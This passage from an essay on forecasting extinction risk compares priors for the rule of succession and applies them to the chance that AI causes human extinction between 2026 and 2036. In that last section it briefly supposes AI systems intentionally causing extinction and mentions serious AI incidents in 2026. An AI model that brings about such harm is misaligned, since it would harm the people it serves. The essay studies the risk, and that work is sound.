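With a floor of one in a billion per year and a record of 200,000 years, εT is 0.0002. The natural logarithm of 1/εT is 8.52, and subtracting 0.577 leaves 7.94. The risk per century is then 1/(2,000 × 7.94), or about 1 in 16,000, the same as adding one eighth of a virtual success would give.

The choice of floor is largely guesswork, but it has a limited effect on the estimate, which reaches zero only if the floor is zero. Lowering the floor from one in a billion to one in a trillion reduces the estimate only to about 1 in 30,000, because each tenfold reduction in the floor adds about 4,600 to the number after "1 in".

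If humanity has survived two transitions, a log-uniform prior from one in a billion to 1 on the risk per transition gives a risk of about 1 in 58 at the next one. Raising the prior's lower bound to one in a thousand gives 1 in 16. Both figures depend mostly on the prior, because surviving two transitions reduced the estimates by less than a factor of three, from 1 in 21 and 1 in 7 respectively.

A log-uniform prior can also imply high risks early on. If it covers annual rates from one in a billion to 1, it gives humanity a 25% chance of extinction in its first century. That is lower than the uniform prior's 50% but still hard to believe.

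### Half the weight on zero

Haldane also proposed a very different prior in 1932, for people who think an event may be impossible. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2024), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, illustrate the problem he was trying to solve with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed this for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Yet Laplace's rule gives only about a 50% chance that the same number of further cases will contain no exception, and no chance that the conjecture is true for all even numbers.

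Haldane's solution was to put half of the prior weight on there being no exceptions and spread the other half uniformly. Applied to extinction, this means starting with a 50% probability that the hazard rate is exactly zero. A zero hazard rate predicts n survivals with certainty, while the uniform half gives them a probability of 1/(n + 1). After n survivals, the probability that the hazard rate is above zero is therefore 1/(n + 2). If it is above zero, Laplace's rule gives a further 1/(n + 2) for extinction on the next trial, so the overall risk is

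1/(n + 2)²

For the next century, this is 1/2,002², or about 1 in 4 million. For the next transition it is 1 in 16.

Jeffreys defended this kind of reasoning in a passage quoted in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015). He argued that if a value could have been anywhere in a wide range, it would be "a remarkable coincidence" for it to lie in the narrow stretch near zero. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), he also thought that certain occurrence deserved its own weight, because a general rule might make every member of a population alike. If certain survival and certain extinction each get a quarter of the weight, the risk after n survived trials is 2/((n + 2)(n + 3)), or about 1 in 2 million for the next century and 1 in 10 for the next transition.

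Even a small weight on zero has a large effect when the record is long. If the weight is w, the risk on the next trial is

(1 − w)/((n + 2)(nw + 1))

Haldane's printed version omits the factor 1 − w, so it gives exceptions a positive probability even for someone certain that there are none. A weight of 1% reduces the risk for the next century from 1 in 2,002 to about 1 in 42,000, but reduces the risk for the next transition only from 25% to 24%.

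### Why the unit matters again

Switching between years and centuries hardly changes the estimate for a 200,000-year record under the uniform prior, but changes it a hundredfold if the prior puts half its weight on a hazard rate of zero. With that second prior, the probability that the rate is above zero is 1/200,002 after 200,000 yearly trials. If the rate is above zero, the chance of extinction within a hundred years is 100/200,101, and multiplying the two gives about 1 in 400 million. Trials of a thousand years give about 1 in 400,000, and the risk approaches zero as the trials get shorter.

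The difference comes from the half of the prior that is not on zero. That half gives 200,000 years of survival a probability of 1 in 200,001 with yearly trials and 1 in 2,001 with century-long trials. Under the uniform prior alone, this made no difference to the forecast because there was no other hypothesis to compare it with. Here the other hypothesis is zero hazard, and the lower the probability that the uniform half gives to the survival record, the more weight moves to zero.

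An estimator can therefore remove the effect by using the same competing hypothesis in both units. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a version of the rule that replaces the uniform half with a distribution that has extra virtual survivals. If an estimator counting in years starts with 100 virtual years of survival instead of one, the risk for the next century becomes (100/200,200)², which is exactly (1/2,002)².

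A more plausible alternative to zero hazard changes the answer much more. Suppose the half of the prior that is not on zero is log-uniform between one in a billion and 1 per year. That half then gives humanity's survival a probability of 38%, so the record raises the probability of zero hazard only from 50% to 72%. The risk for the next century is about 1 in 57,000. The figure of 1 in 4 million is due more to how poorly the uniform prior predicts survival than to any strong evidence that extinction is impossible.

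### When zero hazard is a serious hypothesis

Laplace's defenders could insist, as De Morgan did, that no amount of experience justifies belief in a universal law. Zabell calls this position "stonewalling". He argues that giving a law a prior probability of zero amounts to certainty that it is false, so leaving it out is not neutral. This is a good argument for putting some prior weight on the event's chance being exactly zero when the law might be true.

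Haldane's rule is unsuitable for human extinction from all causes. After 2,000 centuries of survival, it implies a 99.95% probability that humanity will never die out. Species die out and large asteroids strike the Earth, so people already know enough to reject a hazard rate of exactly zero.

The hypothesis that an event is impossible makes more sense for a single proposed mechanism. Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air, but if such a reaction was physically impossible, it was impossible in every test. Bostrom's urn of inventions may similarly contain no black balls, which are technologies that destroy their inventors by default. After 24 safe draws from an urn of 1,000 balls, the uniform prior gives a 2.5% chance that no black balls remain. If half the prior weight is on an urn without black balls, that chance is 96%, and the risk on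 the next draw falls from 1 in 26 to 1 in 676. People could therefore accept the same record of 24 safe inventions and still disagree about whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is obvious or far-fetched.

Often, though, "zero" stands for a risk too small to worry about, and treating it as exactly zero can distort the result. If the half of the prior weight placed on zero is moved to an annual hazard rate of 1 in 100 million, the risk for the next century is about 1 in 800,000 with century-long trials and about 1 in a million with yearly ones. The small hazard rate now accounts for most of the risk, so the estimate depends much less on the time unit.

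### Reporting a range

Peter Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) proposed that people without prior information should not choose a single prior. His example is a bag of coloured marbles with unknown contents. The probability that the next marble is red should not depend on whether someone counts blue and green separately or groups them as "not red", but it does under the uniform and Jeffreys priors.

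Walley's model, called the imprecise Dirichlet model, uses every prior that adds a total of s virtual observations, however they are divided among the outcomes. It then reports the lowest and highest resulting probabilities. If an event has occurred r times in n trials, the probability on the next trial lies between

r/(n + s) and (r + s)/(n + s)

In Bernard's account of the marble example, one of six draws is red. With s equal to 1, the probability of red on the next draw is between 1/7 and 2/7. Before any draws, the range is 0 to 1. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (2021) gives this range as the way to represent a complete lack of information.

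For extinction, r is zero. With s equal to 1, the probability ranges from 0 to 1/2,001 for the next century and from 0 to 1/3 for the next transition. The lower end of both ranges is Haldane's zero. The upper end for a century is the time-invariant rule's estimate, which is the same whether the trials are years or centuries. Each range contains all the corresponding estimates from single priors below.

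| Prior | Risk in the next century, after 2,000 centuries | Risk at the next transition, after two |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 2,002 | 1 in 4 |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 4,002 | 1 in 6 |
| Log-uniform, lowest rate one in a billion (per year or per transition) | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 58 |
| Half the weight on zero | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 16 |
| Haldane | 0, or no answer | 0, or no answer |

The ranges still depend on s, for which Walley suggested 1 or 2. Setting s to 2 raises the upper ends to 1/1,001 and 1/2. Bernard notes that as s approaches zero the model becomes Haldane's prior, under which estimates respond too quickly to data, and that as s grows without limit the data no longer change the estimates.

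Engineers have had this problem with failures they have never seen. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, consider a system with four redundant components and a record of 36 failures, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. Before seeing the record, the analyst expected three components to fail together in 1.5% of cases. With s equal to 2, the estimate falls to less than 0.1%, and they conclude that the model "learns too fast" from a count of zero. They suggest choosing s by asking how many trials without the event it would take to halve the upper probability, and they choose 10 for their example.

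With s equal to 10, the upper end is 1 in 201 for the next century and 83% for the next transition. The second range is too wide to be much use as an estimate. An analyst can narrow it by limiting the prior: assuming in advance that the risk at a transition is at most 10% lowers the upper end from 83% to 8%. That limit has to come from knowledge of the danger, but the model was designed to work without such knowledge.

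Applying the model to hazard rates requires such a limit. Troffaes and colleagues show that if an analyst fixes only the amount of virtual observation time, the upper estimate of the rate is infinite however long the real record is. This is because a virtual century could contain any number of events, whereas a trial can contain at most one extinction.

### Being indifferent between which possibilities?

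Behind the uniform prior is the principle of indifference, which says that possibilities are equally probable if nobody knows a reason to favour one over another. The trouble is that a person can list the same possibilities in different ways. Someone who knows nothing about the hazard rate also knows nothing about its square root, its logarithm or the average time until extinction, but an even spread over one is uneven over the others. For the next century, after 200,000 years of survival:

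- An even spread over the hazard rate gives a risk of 1 in 2,001.
- An even spread over its square root gives 1 in 4,002, since this is the Jeffreys prior.
- An even spread over its logarithm gives 1 in 16,000, with a floor of one in a billion per year.
- An even spread over average waiting times of up to a billion years gives about 1 in 1.3 million.

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of more than 600, and each has an equal claim to represent ignorance.

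Zabell traces objections of this kind to the logician George Boole and the German philosopher Johannes von Kries. A common defence is that the principle applies only when people have no relevant knowledge. Zabell replies that anyone who understands the words describing an event already knows something about it. The English logician William Stanley Jevons tried to avoid this by using an adjective meant to be meaningless, in the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive". John Maynard Keynes pointed out that people still know what "coefficient" and "positive" mean. He asked whether every statement in Arabic has an even chance of being true for someone who knows no Arabic. Extinction is a familiar concept, and anyone who knows what a species is has reason to doubt that humanity faced even odds of extinction in its first century.

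Von Kries and others instead adopted what they called the principle of cogent reason, which holds that possibilities are equally probable only if people's positive knowledge is balanced between them, as it is for the faces of a symmetrical die. This principle avoids the contradictions, but it gives no support for applying the uniform prior to extinction, because extinction and survival have no such symmetry.

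Jeffreys's rule gives the same answer whether the risk is described by a hazard rate or a waiting time. It does this by making the prior depend on how the data are collected. Walley's model avoids choosing a single prior and gives a range of estimates, but the lower end of that range stays at zero for as long as humanity survives.

Zabell sides with de Finetti, who held that possibilities are equally probable only when someone judges them to be. De Finetti showed that people who start with different priors will, after a long enough record of exchangeable trials, nearly all expect the future frequency to be close to the past one. This is reassuring for events that happen fairly often, but the past frequency of extinction is zero, and 1 in 2,002 and 1 in 4 million are both close to zero. The difference between them matters a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction.

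Physicists face the same difficulty when they search for events they may never detect. Astone and D'Agostini (1999), in *Inferring the intensity of Poisson processes at the limit of the detector sensitivity*, discuss how to report the rate of gravitational-wave bursts when a search may have found none. They call the search for a unique and objective formula for limits on this rate a false problem, because a measurement always modifies existing knowledge. If a thermometer in a comfortable room reads 2.5 °C, for example, people conclude that the thermometer is broken. Someone estimating extinction risk also has relevant knowledge before looking at humanity's record, including how long other species have lasted.

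## Building a prior from other species and checking it against the record

The uniform prior gives a 50% chance of extinction in the first trial and a 91% chance within the first ten, however long a trial is. Those ten trials are humanity's first ten centuries if a trial lasts a century, or its first decade if a trial lasts a year. The Jeffreys prior also starts at 50% and reaches 82% over ten trials. Anyone who knew how long other animal species last would reject all of these figures.

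A long record only partly corrects a starting probability that is too high. Davidson, who met this problem when forecasting AGI, notes that lowering the starting probability to a sensible level also lowers the estimate after the failed trials. His example is a new building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule gives even odds that it will come down within another month, but most buildings last far longer. The rule works well only for things that have already outlasted expectations by a wide margin. If species typically last much longer than humanity's 200,000 years, humanity is more like the new building, and the rule overstates its risk of extinction.

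### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson's remedy keeps the form of Laplace's rule but takes the starting point from comparable cases. Let the first-trial probability be 1/N and let v be the number of virtual successes. The prior then amounts to v imaginary extinctions in vN imaginary trials. After n survived trials there are still v extinctions, now in vN + n trials, so the risk at the next trial is

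v/(vN + n) = 1/(N + n/v)

The uniform and Jeffreys priors both have N = 2. The uniform prior has v = 1, which gives 1/(n + 2), and the Jeffreys prior has v = 1/2, which gives 1/(2n + 2).

N represents how dangerous a trial seemed beforehand, and v, the number of virtual successes, represents how firmly the estimator held that view. If v is 1, the event has an even chance of happening within the first N − 1 trials. Davidson chooses v by asking which updates look reasonable. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1 in 100. If v is 0.1, 50 trials without the event cut the estimate to 1 in 600, which he finds too drastic because 50 failures are not very surprising at those odds. If v is 10, 100 trials without the event cut it only to 1 in 110, which he finds too small a change. For AGI he prefers values of v from 0.5 to 1.

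To choose N, he looks for reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble the one in question. He estimates a first-trial probability from each group and gives more weight to those that seem more relevant. One of his four classes for AGI is ambitious goals that established scientific fields have achieved. The 11 examples in this class took a median of 75 years. Another class is notable mathematical conjectures, each of which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least informative class because he doubts that resolving one is much like building AGI.

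Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer on the method, stresses that the choice of these classes is subjective and greatly affects the conclusions. That is a weakness, but a starting figure of 1/2 is no less subjective, and people can at least debate evidence about comparable cases.

### A prior from the lifespans of mammals

For extinction, the obvious reference class is other species. A common rough figure for the lifespan of a mammal species is one million years, or 10,000 centuries. A species with that average lifespan has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in any given century, so N is 10,000. Humanity has survived 2,000 centuries. With one virtual success, the risk in the next century is

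1/(10,000 + 2,000) = 1 in 12,000

This probability is about a sixth of the uniform prior's 1 in 2,002 and a third of the Jeffreys prior's 1 in 4,002. The median forecast of humanity's remaining time rises by a similar factor, from 200,000 years under Laplace's rule to 1.2 million years under the species-based prior.

The unit of time now has almost no effect, even before the record grows long. An estimator who counts in years sets N at 1,000,000 and n at 200,000, and gets a risk of 1 in 12,001 over the next hundred years. To see why, let L be the typical lifespan and u the length of a trial, both in years, so that N is L/u. With one virtual success, the risk over the next t years after T years of survival is

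t/(L + T + t − u)

The unit appears only as a small amount subtracted from more than a million years. Under the uniform prior, N is always 2, so L is 2u. Someone who counts in centuries therefore starts with a typical lifespan of two centuries, or two years if they count in years. Replacing L with 2u gives t/(T + t + u) again, the formula under which the seismologists disagreed about earthquakes.

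The million-year figure is rough, so the table tries others.

| Typical lifespan of a species | Risk in the next century, half a virtual success | One virtual success | Ten virtual successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 years | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 10,200 |
| 2 million years | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 20,200 |

The lifespan matters more than the number of virtual successes. That number reflects how much species differ in their risk of extinction. With one virtual success and a lifespan of a million years, the prior gives a 90% probability that humanity's hazard rate lies between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 330,000 per year. That wide range makes sense if some mammals are far more vulnerable than others. Ten virtual successes would suit someone sure that humans face close to the average risk.

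Humanity's own record changes these estimates little. The estimated risk of extinction was 1 in 10,000 per century before counting any of humanity's survival, and counting 2,000 safe centuries lowered it only to 1 in 12,000. Someone who ignored the human record and assumed an expected lifespan of 1.2 million years would reach the same estimate.

### How well each prior predicted survival

In the 2019 exchange between Ord and MacAskill about pivotal events, another participant asked how likely it was, under Ord's prior, that the most influential century had already passed. Ord answered that it was quite likely, and that this was a problem for his prior, though not for MacAskill's, if no such century had yet occurred. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of 2,000 uneventful centuries is 1 in 2,001. Ord conceded that this reflected poorly on his prior, but he did not think it quite ruled the prior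 out.

The problem is more serious for extinction, because it clearly hasn't happened yet. The table shows the probability of humanity surviving for 200,000 years under each prior.

| Prior | Century-long trials | Yearly trials |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Jeffreys | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Species-based, one virtual success | 83% | 83% |

Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of surviving n trials is about 1/√(πn), or about 1 in 79 for 2,000 centuries. Under the species-based prior, it is (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). With N = 10,000, that is 9,999/11,999, or about 83%, for the same 2,000 centuries.

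A prior that gave the record a low probability loses support only if another prior gave it a higher one, and MacAskill proposed making that comparison. He suggested that someone who began by spreading their belief over many priors should, after 2,000 centuries without the event, give much less weight to both the uniform and the Jeffreys priors. Most of the weight would move to priors that make the event very unlikely in any one century. Ord found the idea interesting and accepted that it would weaken or remove his argument that giving even modest weight to his prior would produce a substantial probability of a pivotal event. That argument holds if the estimator updates each prior separately and then averages the results with the original weights, but not if the estimator also updates the weights.

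Suppose that the uniform, Jeffreys and species-based priors each start with a third of the weight. Averaging their present estimates with those weights gives an extinction risk of 1 in 3,600 for the next century. But humanity's survival so far was far more probable under the species-based prior, so its weight should rise to 98.4%, leaving 1.5% for Jeffreys and 0.06% for uniform. The risk is then 1 in 11,600. Even an estimator who started with only 1% on the species-based prior, and split the rest equally between the other two, would end with 56% on it and a risk of 1 in 6,200.

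Davidson at first thought that updating the weights was optional, then found that fixed weights lead to contradictions. In his example, a person gives a 50% probability to each of two hypotheses about a button. Under one, each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, and under the other, the button never makes a sound. With fixed weights, each press has a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But that chance must be at least 50%, because the person thinks it 50% likely that the button is always silent.

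The comparison does not show that the million-year lifespan is correct. A prior based on a lifespan of 100 million years would have given humanity a 99.8% chance of lasting this long, and a prior that ruled out extinction would have given 100%. If the million-year and 100-million-year priors start with equal weight, survival shifts the weights only to 46% and 54%, and the risk for the next century is about 1 in 26,000. Humanity's survival is evidence against priors that made early extinction likely, but it barely distinguishes among the others. Support for the million-year figure has to come from data on other mammal species, and adjusting the figure to fit humanity's survival would count the same evidence twice.

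### Extinction divided into kinds

MacAskill raised a further objection to Laplace's rule in the same exchange. Suppose an estimator applies the rule to the event that some group permanently locks in its values this century, and then to the lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values and of each of two varieties of utilitarianism. All five events get the same probability, although the first includes the other four. By listing enough specific kinds of lock-in, the estimator could conclude that one of them is almost certain to happen. MacAskill said he was less confident about this objection than about his others, but it seems serious to methodical estimators because nothing in the rule limits the list.

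Dividing extinction into kinds has the same effect, as with the three dangers that all began in 1945. This can happen even with a long record. After 2,000 centuries of survival, the uniform prior gives each kind of extinction only a 1 in 2,002 chance in the next century, but the combined risk from a thousand independent kinds is 39%.

Ord agreed that there was a problem and linked it to the choice of the first period, to which the rule gives even odds. He proposed asking, for each type of event, over what period one would expect it to have an even chance of occurring. More specific events get longer periods. Laplace's rule then tracks how the estimate should fall as time passes without the event, rather than serving as a principle of indifference. Ord expected the resulting distribution to have much the same shape as before, stretched over a longer time, but was not sure.

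This amounts to Davidson's method with one virtual success, since N − 1 trials is the period over which the event has an even chance. It nearly removes the problem. Suppose an estimator divides extinction into ten equally likely kinds and gives each an N of 100,000 centuries instead of 10,000. The combined risk for the next century is then approximately

10 × 1/(100,000 + 2,000) = 1 in 10,200

The undivided estimate was 1 in 12,000. The two differ because ten kinds with one virtual success each bring ten imaginary extinctions in total, so the survived centuries have less influence. Giving each kind a tenth of a virtual success removes the discrepancy:

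10 × 1/(100,000 + 2,000/0.1) = 1 in 12,000

Adding up the probabilities of several events can also show that a first-trial probability is too high. Davidson supposed that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in the next ten years. This gave him an upper limit of about 1 in 100 for each technology's first-trial probability, though he put little trust in the exact number. Someone who has assigned separate risks to asteroids, volcanoes, pandemics and wars can likewise check whether the total is believable.

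### Whether mammals are a good guide to humans

As with the mathematical conjectures, the data on mammals may be good but not very relevant. Humans are unusually widespread and adaptable, which suggests a typical lifespan longer than a million years even when only natural dangers are counted. A narrower reference class suggests a shorter one. The Neanderthals disappeared roughly 550,000 years after their line split from that of modern humans, and an N of 5,500 gives a risk of 1 in 7,500 for the next century. But modern humans probably contributed to their disappearance and now face no comparable rival.

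Fossil lifespans are also an imperfect measure of extinction risk. A species can disappear from the record by gradually evolving into another, without any population dying out, and counting these cases as extinctions overstates the risk. But short-lived and rare species are less likely to leave fossils, which makes the average lifespan look too long. Correcting for these biases might change the estimate by a factor of a few, which is small compared with the gap between 1 in 12,000 and some of the estimates from other clocks.

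Technology is a much bigger difficulty. No other mammal has built nuclear weapons or engineered a pathogen, so mammal lifespans contain no information about how often such technologies end a species. The right reference class would be technological species, but humanity is the only known member, and its outcome is still undecided. Davidson faced a similar shortage when he looked for past technologies with as much impact as AGI. He found very few candidates, possibly none, so he gave that class less weight.

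An estimator can allow for new dangers by adding a second hypothesis. Suppose there is a 10% probability that modern technology has raised the hazard rate to 1% per century, and a 90% probability that the species-based prior still applies. The risk for the next century is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 1/12,000 = about 1 in 930

More than nine tenths of this comes from the first hypothesis. Humanity's survival greatly reduced the weight on the uniform prior in the earlier mixture, but it barely changes the weight on this hypothesis, because humanity would have had a 99% chance of surviving the 81 years since 1945 at the higher rate. The total risk depends far more on the 10% and the 1%, neither of which comes from fossils, than on how long mammal species last. The species-based prior therefore works best as an estimate of the natural background risk.

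### What a single average leaves out

The computer scientist Joe Halpern, one of the academics who reviewed Davidson's report, objected to combining several priors into one probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of completely unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, but we know much more about the first. Halpern wanted to keep a set of priors with a weight on each, so that users could see how much confidence lay behind the forecast. In the mixture above, one hypothesis gives a risk of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 12,000, but the combined estimate of 1 in 930 would be the same if both gave 1 in 930.

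The distinction can change a decision. In his reply, Davidson considered whether to invest in AI safety given five equally weighted forecasts, only one of which puts AGI near. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. The expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises the average would not invest. Halpern's preferred rule weights each forecast and minimises the largest regret, meaning the shortfall from the best available choice. With equal weights, the largest regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so his rule favours investing. Davidson said he had left such rules out to begin with the simplest version of the analysis.

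Halpern also thought the report gave too little attention to changes over time. A government hostile to AI research could lower the chance of success, and each breakthrough would require new parameters. Davidson had tested models in which AGI needs several steps in sequence. After about fifty years, their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, if both gave the same probability of success in the first hundred years. That result helps little with extinction, because the estimator has no independent way to set the probability for the first hundred years of a new danger.

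Halpern still worried about considerations nobody had thought of. He guessed that ten smart people would think of more relevant factors, and he would not have bet money on the report's conclusions. Adding virtual successes cannot represent this doubt, because it only makes the estimator more confident in the reference class already chosen. Using more reference classes helps somewhat, but none of them would include a danger without precedent.

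## Applying survival counts to AI risk

Estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction in the ten years from late 2026 to late 2036 can test all the choices discussed so far. AI has never caused human extinction, so the estimator can apply the rule of succession after deciding what to count. With a uniform prior, the estimates range from 0.005% to almost 100%, depending on what the estimator counts.

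| What counts as a trial | Trials survived | Trials in the next ten years | Risk in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since *Homo sapiens* arose | 200,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Years since 2012 | 14 | 10 | 40% |
| Doublings, since 2012, of the compute used in the largest training runs | 30 | 23 | 43% |
| Units of compute, added up over all training | All compute used so far | Almost ten million times as much | Almost 100% |
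| Great transitions, with AI as the third | 2 | 1 | 25% |

The estimates for years, doublings and transitions all come from m/(n + m + 1), where n is the number of trials survived and m is the number to come. For doublings, the estimate is 23/54. The 25% estimate for transitions applies only if the transition to advanced AI happens within the decade.

The lowest estimate is unsuitable for AI risk because it counts every year of the Stone Age as one in which AI could have killed everyone but did not.

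### Why start in 2012

In 2012 a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its designers trained it on graphics chips, which made a much larger network practical. Developers have since trained ever larger networks, and today's most capable systems came from that work.

This makes 2012 a sensible start date for measuring the growth of compute, but it is harder to defend as the start of the danger, because a program that labelled photographs could not have caused human extinction. The estimate falls to 10/81, or 12%, if we start in 1956, when AI research began, and rises to 10/14, or 71%, if we start in 2023.

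When Davidson used compute to forecast AGI, he faced a similar choice of start date. He gave half the weight to 1956 and half to the time when the compute needed to run a human brain first became affordable. For extinction, the equivalent would be the first year in which an AI system could have killed everyone. If no system can do so yet, humanity has survived no trials, and the uniform prior gives a 10/11, or 91%, chance of extinction in the next ten years.

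The compute figures in the table are round assumptions. They put past growth at 30 doublings since 2012, roughly a billionfold increase, and future growth at fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings a year or 23 in a decade. An error in the past count matters little, since 27 past doublings would give a risk of 45% and 33 would give 40%. The growth forecast matters more, since the risk falls to 10/41, or 24%, if compute only doubles each year. The forecast is also doubtful, because another 23 doublings would make the largest training runs about eight million times as large as today's.

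### Why doublings agree with years and total compute does not

When compute grows by the same factor every year, every year contains the same number of doublings, so counting doublings instead of years is like counting months instead of years. The coming decade is 0.71 times as long as the record when measured in years (10/14) and 0.77 times as long when measured in doublings (23/30). With perfectly steady growth, the two ratios would be equal. The estimates of 40% and 43% agree only because growth is nearly steady, so their agreement does not support either one.

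If total compute grows fivefold a year, each year adds four times as much as all previous years combined. With total compute as the time unit, the time-invariant rule then gives an extinction risk of 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, for the coming year. It would have given the same risk for every previous year. Someone who had applied it each year since 2012 would have wrongly expected humanity to die out within a year fourteen times.

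Over ten years, total compute grows by a factor of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, so humanity's chance of survival is 1 in 9.8 million. Even if developers used only as much compute each year as they did last year, the next ten years would add eight times the total so far, and the risk would still be 8/9, or 89%.

A lower prior does not fix the estimate either. Suppose the estimator adjusts the prior so that the risk for the coming year is only 1 in 1,000. With one virtual success and exposure growing fivefold each year, the risk over ten years is still 99.96%, because the decade contains over two million times as much exposure as its first year.

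Counting each calculation as a trial wrongly assumes that every calculation is equally dangerous. If extinction requires some new capability, repeating last year's training run adds little risk, while a run ten times larger might add a lot. Counting each doubling of compute as a trial fits that possibility better.

### How much fourteen years of survival contribute

Under the uniform prior, AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone in 2012. Replacing that starting point with a believable one changes the estimate far more than any evidence from the record does. If the first-year probability is 1/N, with one virtual success, the risk over the next ten years after fourteen years of survival is

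10/(N − 1 + 14 + 10)

Leaving out the 14 gives the risk that the estimator would have assigned without the record.

| First-year probability | Ten-year risk without the record | Ten-year risk with the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (uniform prior) | 91% | 40% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 14% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.99% | 0.98% |

Survival since 2012 substantially lowers the estimate only for people who started with an implausibly high one. It more than halves the estimate for someone who began with even odds of extinction within a year, but lowers it by only about a seventieth for someone who began at 1 in 1,000.

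AI's record of years without large-scale deaths is therefore very weak evidence that the danger is small. It is equally weak evidence for the 40% figure, which is that high because of the uniform prior. Davidson reached a similar conclusion about AGI. In his framework, putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% requires having expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

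Davidson's work on AGI gives a rough guide to the first-year probability of extinction from AI. He favoured a first-year probability for AGI between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and thought anything above 1 in 50 would be difficult to justify. If no AI system short of AGI could cause extinction, the first-year probability of extinction from AI must be lower than that of AGI, so 1 in 50 is close to a ceiling. But a less general system might be enough, for example one that helped somebody design a pathogen. Davidson also chose his range for a field that was just starting, so it doesn't account for how capable AI has become since. Epoch AI counts this among the method's main weaknesses.

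### Four tests for a trial

A survival count is worth using to estimate AI risk only if it meets four conditions. Dividing the trials more finely should hardly change the estimate. Each trial should carry about the same hazard. The prior should give a believable probability of extinction on the first trial. And it should be clear what counts as the event.

Dividing the trials more finely changes most of the estimates only slightly. Counting months since 2012 instead of years raises the estimate from 40% to 42%. Counting 1% increases in compute, the unit Davidson uses, instead of doublings raises it from 42.6% to 43.4%. The estimates from the age of the species and from total compute do not visibly change. The estimate from transitions changes most, rising from 25% to 32% when each transition is split into ten equal stages.

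All five counts fit poorly with the assumption of a constant hazard. In the count of years since the species arose, the hazard from AI was zero until very recently. A constant hazard per transition would mean that the move to farming was as dangerous as the move to AI. A constant hazard per unit of compute would mean that a calculation in an image classifier is as dangerous as one in a system that can write and run its own software. A constant hazard is more plausible per year or per doubling since 2012, but AI systems have become much more capable over that time, so the hazard has probably risen. If the annual hazard doubles every year and will reach 1% in the coming year, the combined risk over the previous fourteen years was only about 1%, and humanity would almost certainly have survived them. At a constant 1% a year, the combined risk would have been 13%.

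The uniform prior gives a 50% chance of extinction on the first trial, whether that trial is the first year of the species, the year 2012, the first doubling or the adoption of farming. This is not credible for any of the counts. An estimator can fix the problem for years and doublings by choosing a lower first-trial probability, but with total compute this only postpones it for a few years.

The outcome has to be extinction caused by AI, which is harder to define than it looks. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a pathogen, some people would blame the system and others the terrorist. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues of forecasters who disagreed about AI, asked separately about extinction caused intentionally by an AI, unintentionally by an AI, and by people using AI deliberately. A group worried about AI gave median probabilities by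 2100 of 12%, 3% and 0.5%, and a sceptical group gave 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Leaving out deliberate misuse would hardly change the worried group's total, but it would roughly halve the sceptics'.

### Incidents that fall short of extinction

AI systems caused or took part in several serious incidents in 2026, none of them remotely close to extinction. In a survival count, such a year counts the same as a quiet one, so it lowers the estimated risk. The same is true of a year with a nuclear near miss. This seems perverse, because a year of serious incidents should not reassure anyone.

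Counting an incident as a success would be a worse mistake. Under the uniform prior, one success in the fourteen years since 2012 would raise the ten-year probability from 40% to 65%, but the 65% would be the probability of another incident, not of extinction.

An estimator could instead count incidents as a separate kind of event and multiply their expected number by the chance that one leads to extinction. If 20 serious incidents are likely in the next decade and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, the risk is 0.2%. Counting can provide the 20 but not the 1 in 10,000, and the number of reported incidents also depends on how many systems are in use and how closely people watch them.

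Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, fitted statistical distributions to past AI incidents to estimate the chance that one kills eight billion people. The estimated risk over fifty years ranged from zero to about 0.1%, and he called the fit tenuous and poor. The method works better for asteroids because physics connects the small impacts people have recorded with the large ones they have not, whereas nothing comparable connects AI incidents such as security breaches with human extinction.

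Incidents are more useful as evidence about the hazard itself. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a sceptic who puts the risk from AI by 2100 at 1% and the chance of an informative warning sign before 2030 at 20%. If the sign appears, the sceptic's estimate of the risk rises to 3.4%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.4%. Either result would change the sceptic's estimate far more than fourteen years of survival would change an estimate that starts at 1 in 1,000. How much a particular incident should change an estimate depends on what the system did and why, which a count leaves out.

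### What forecasters predicted in 2022

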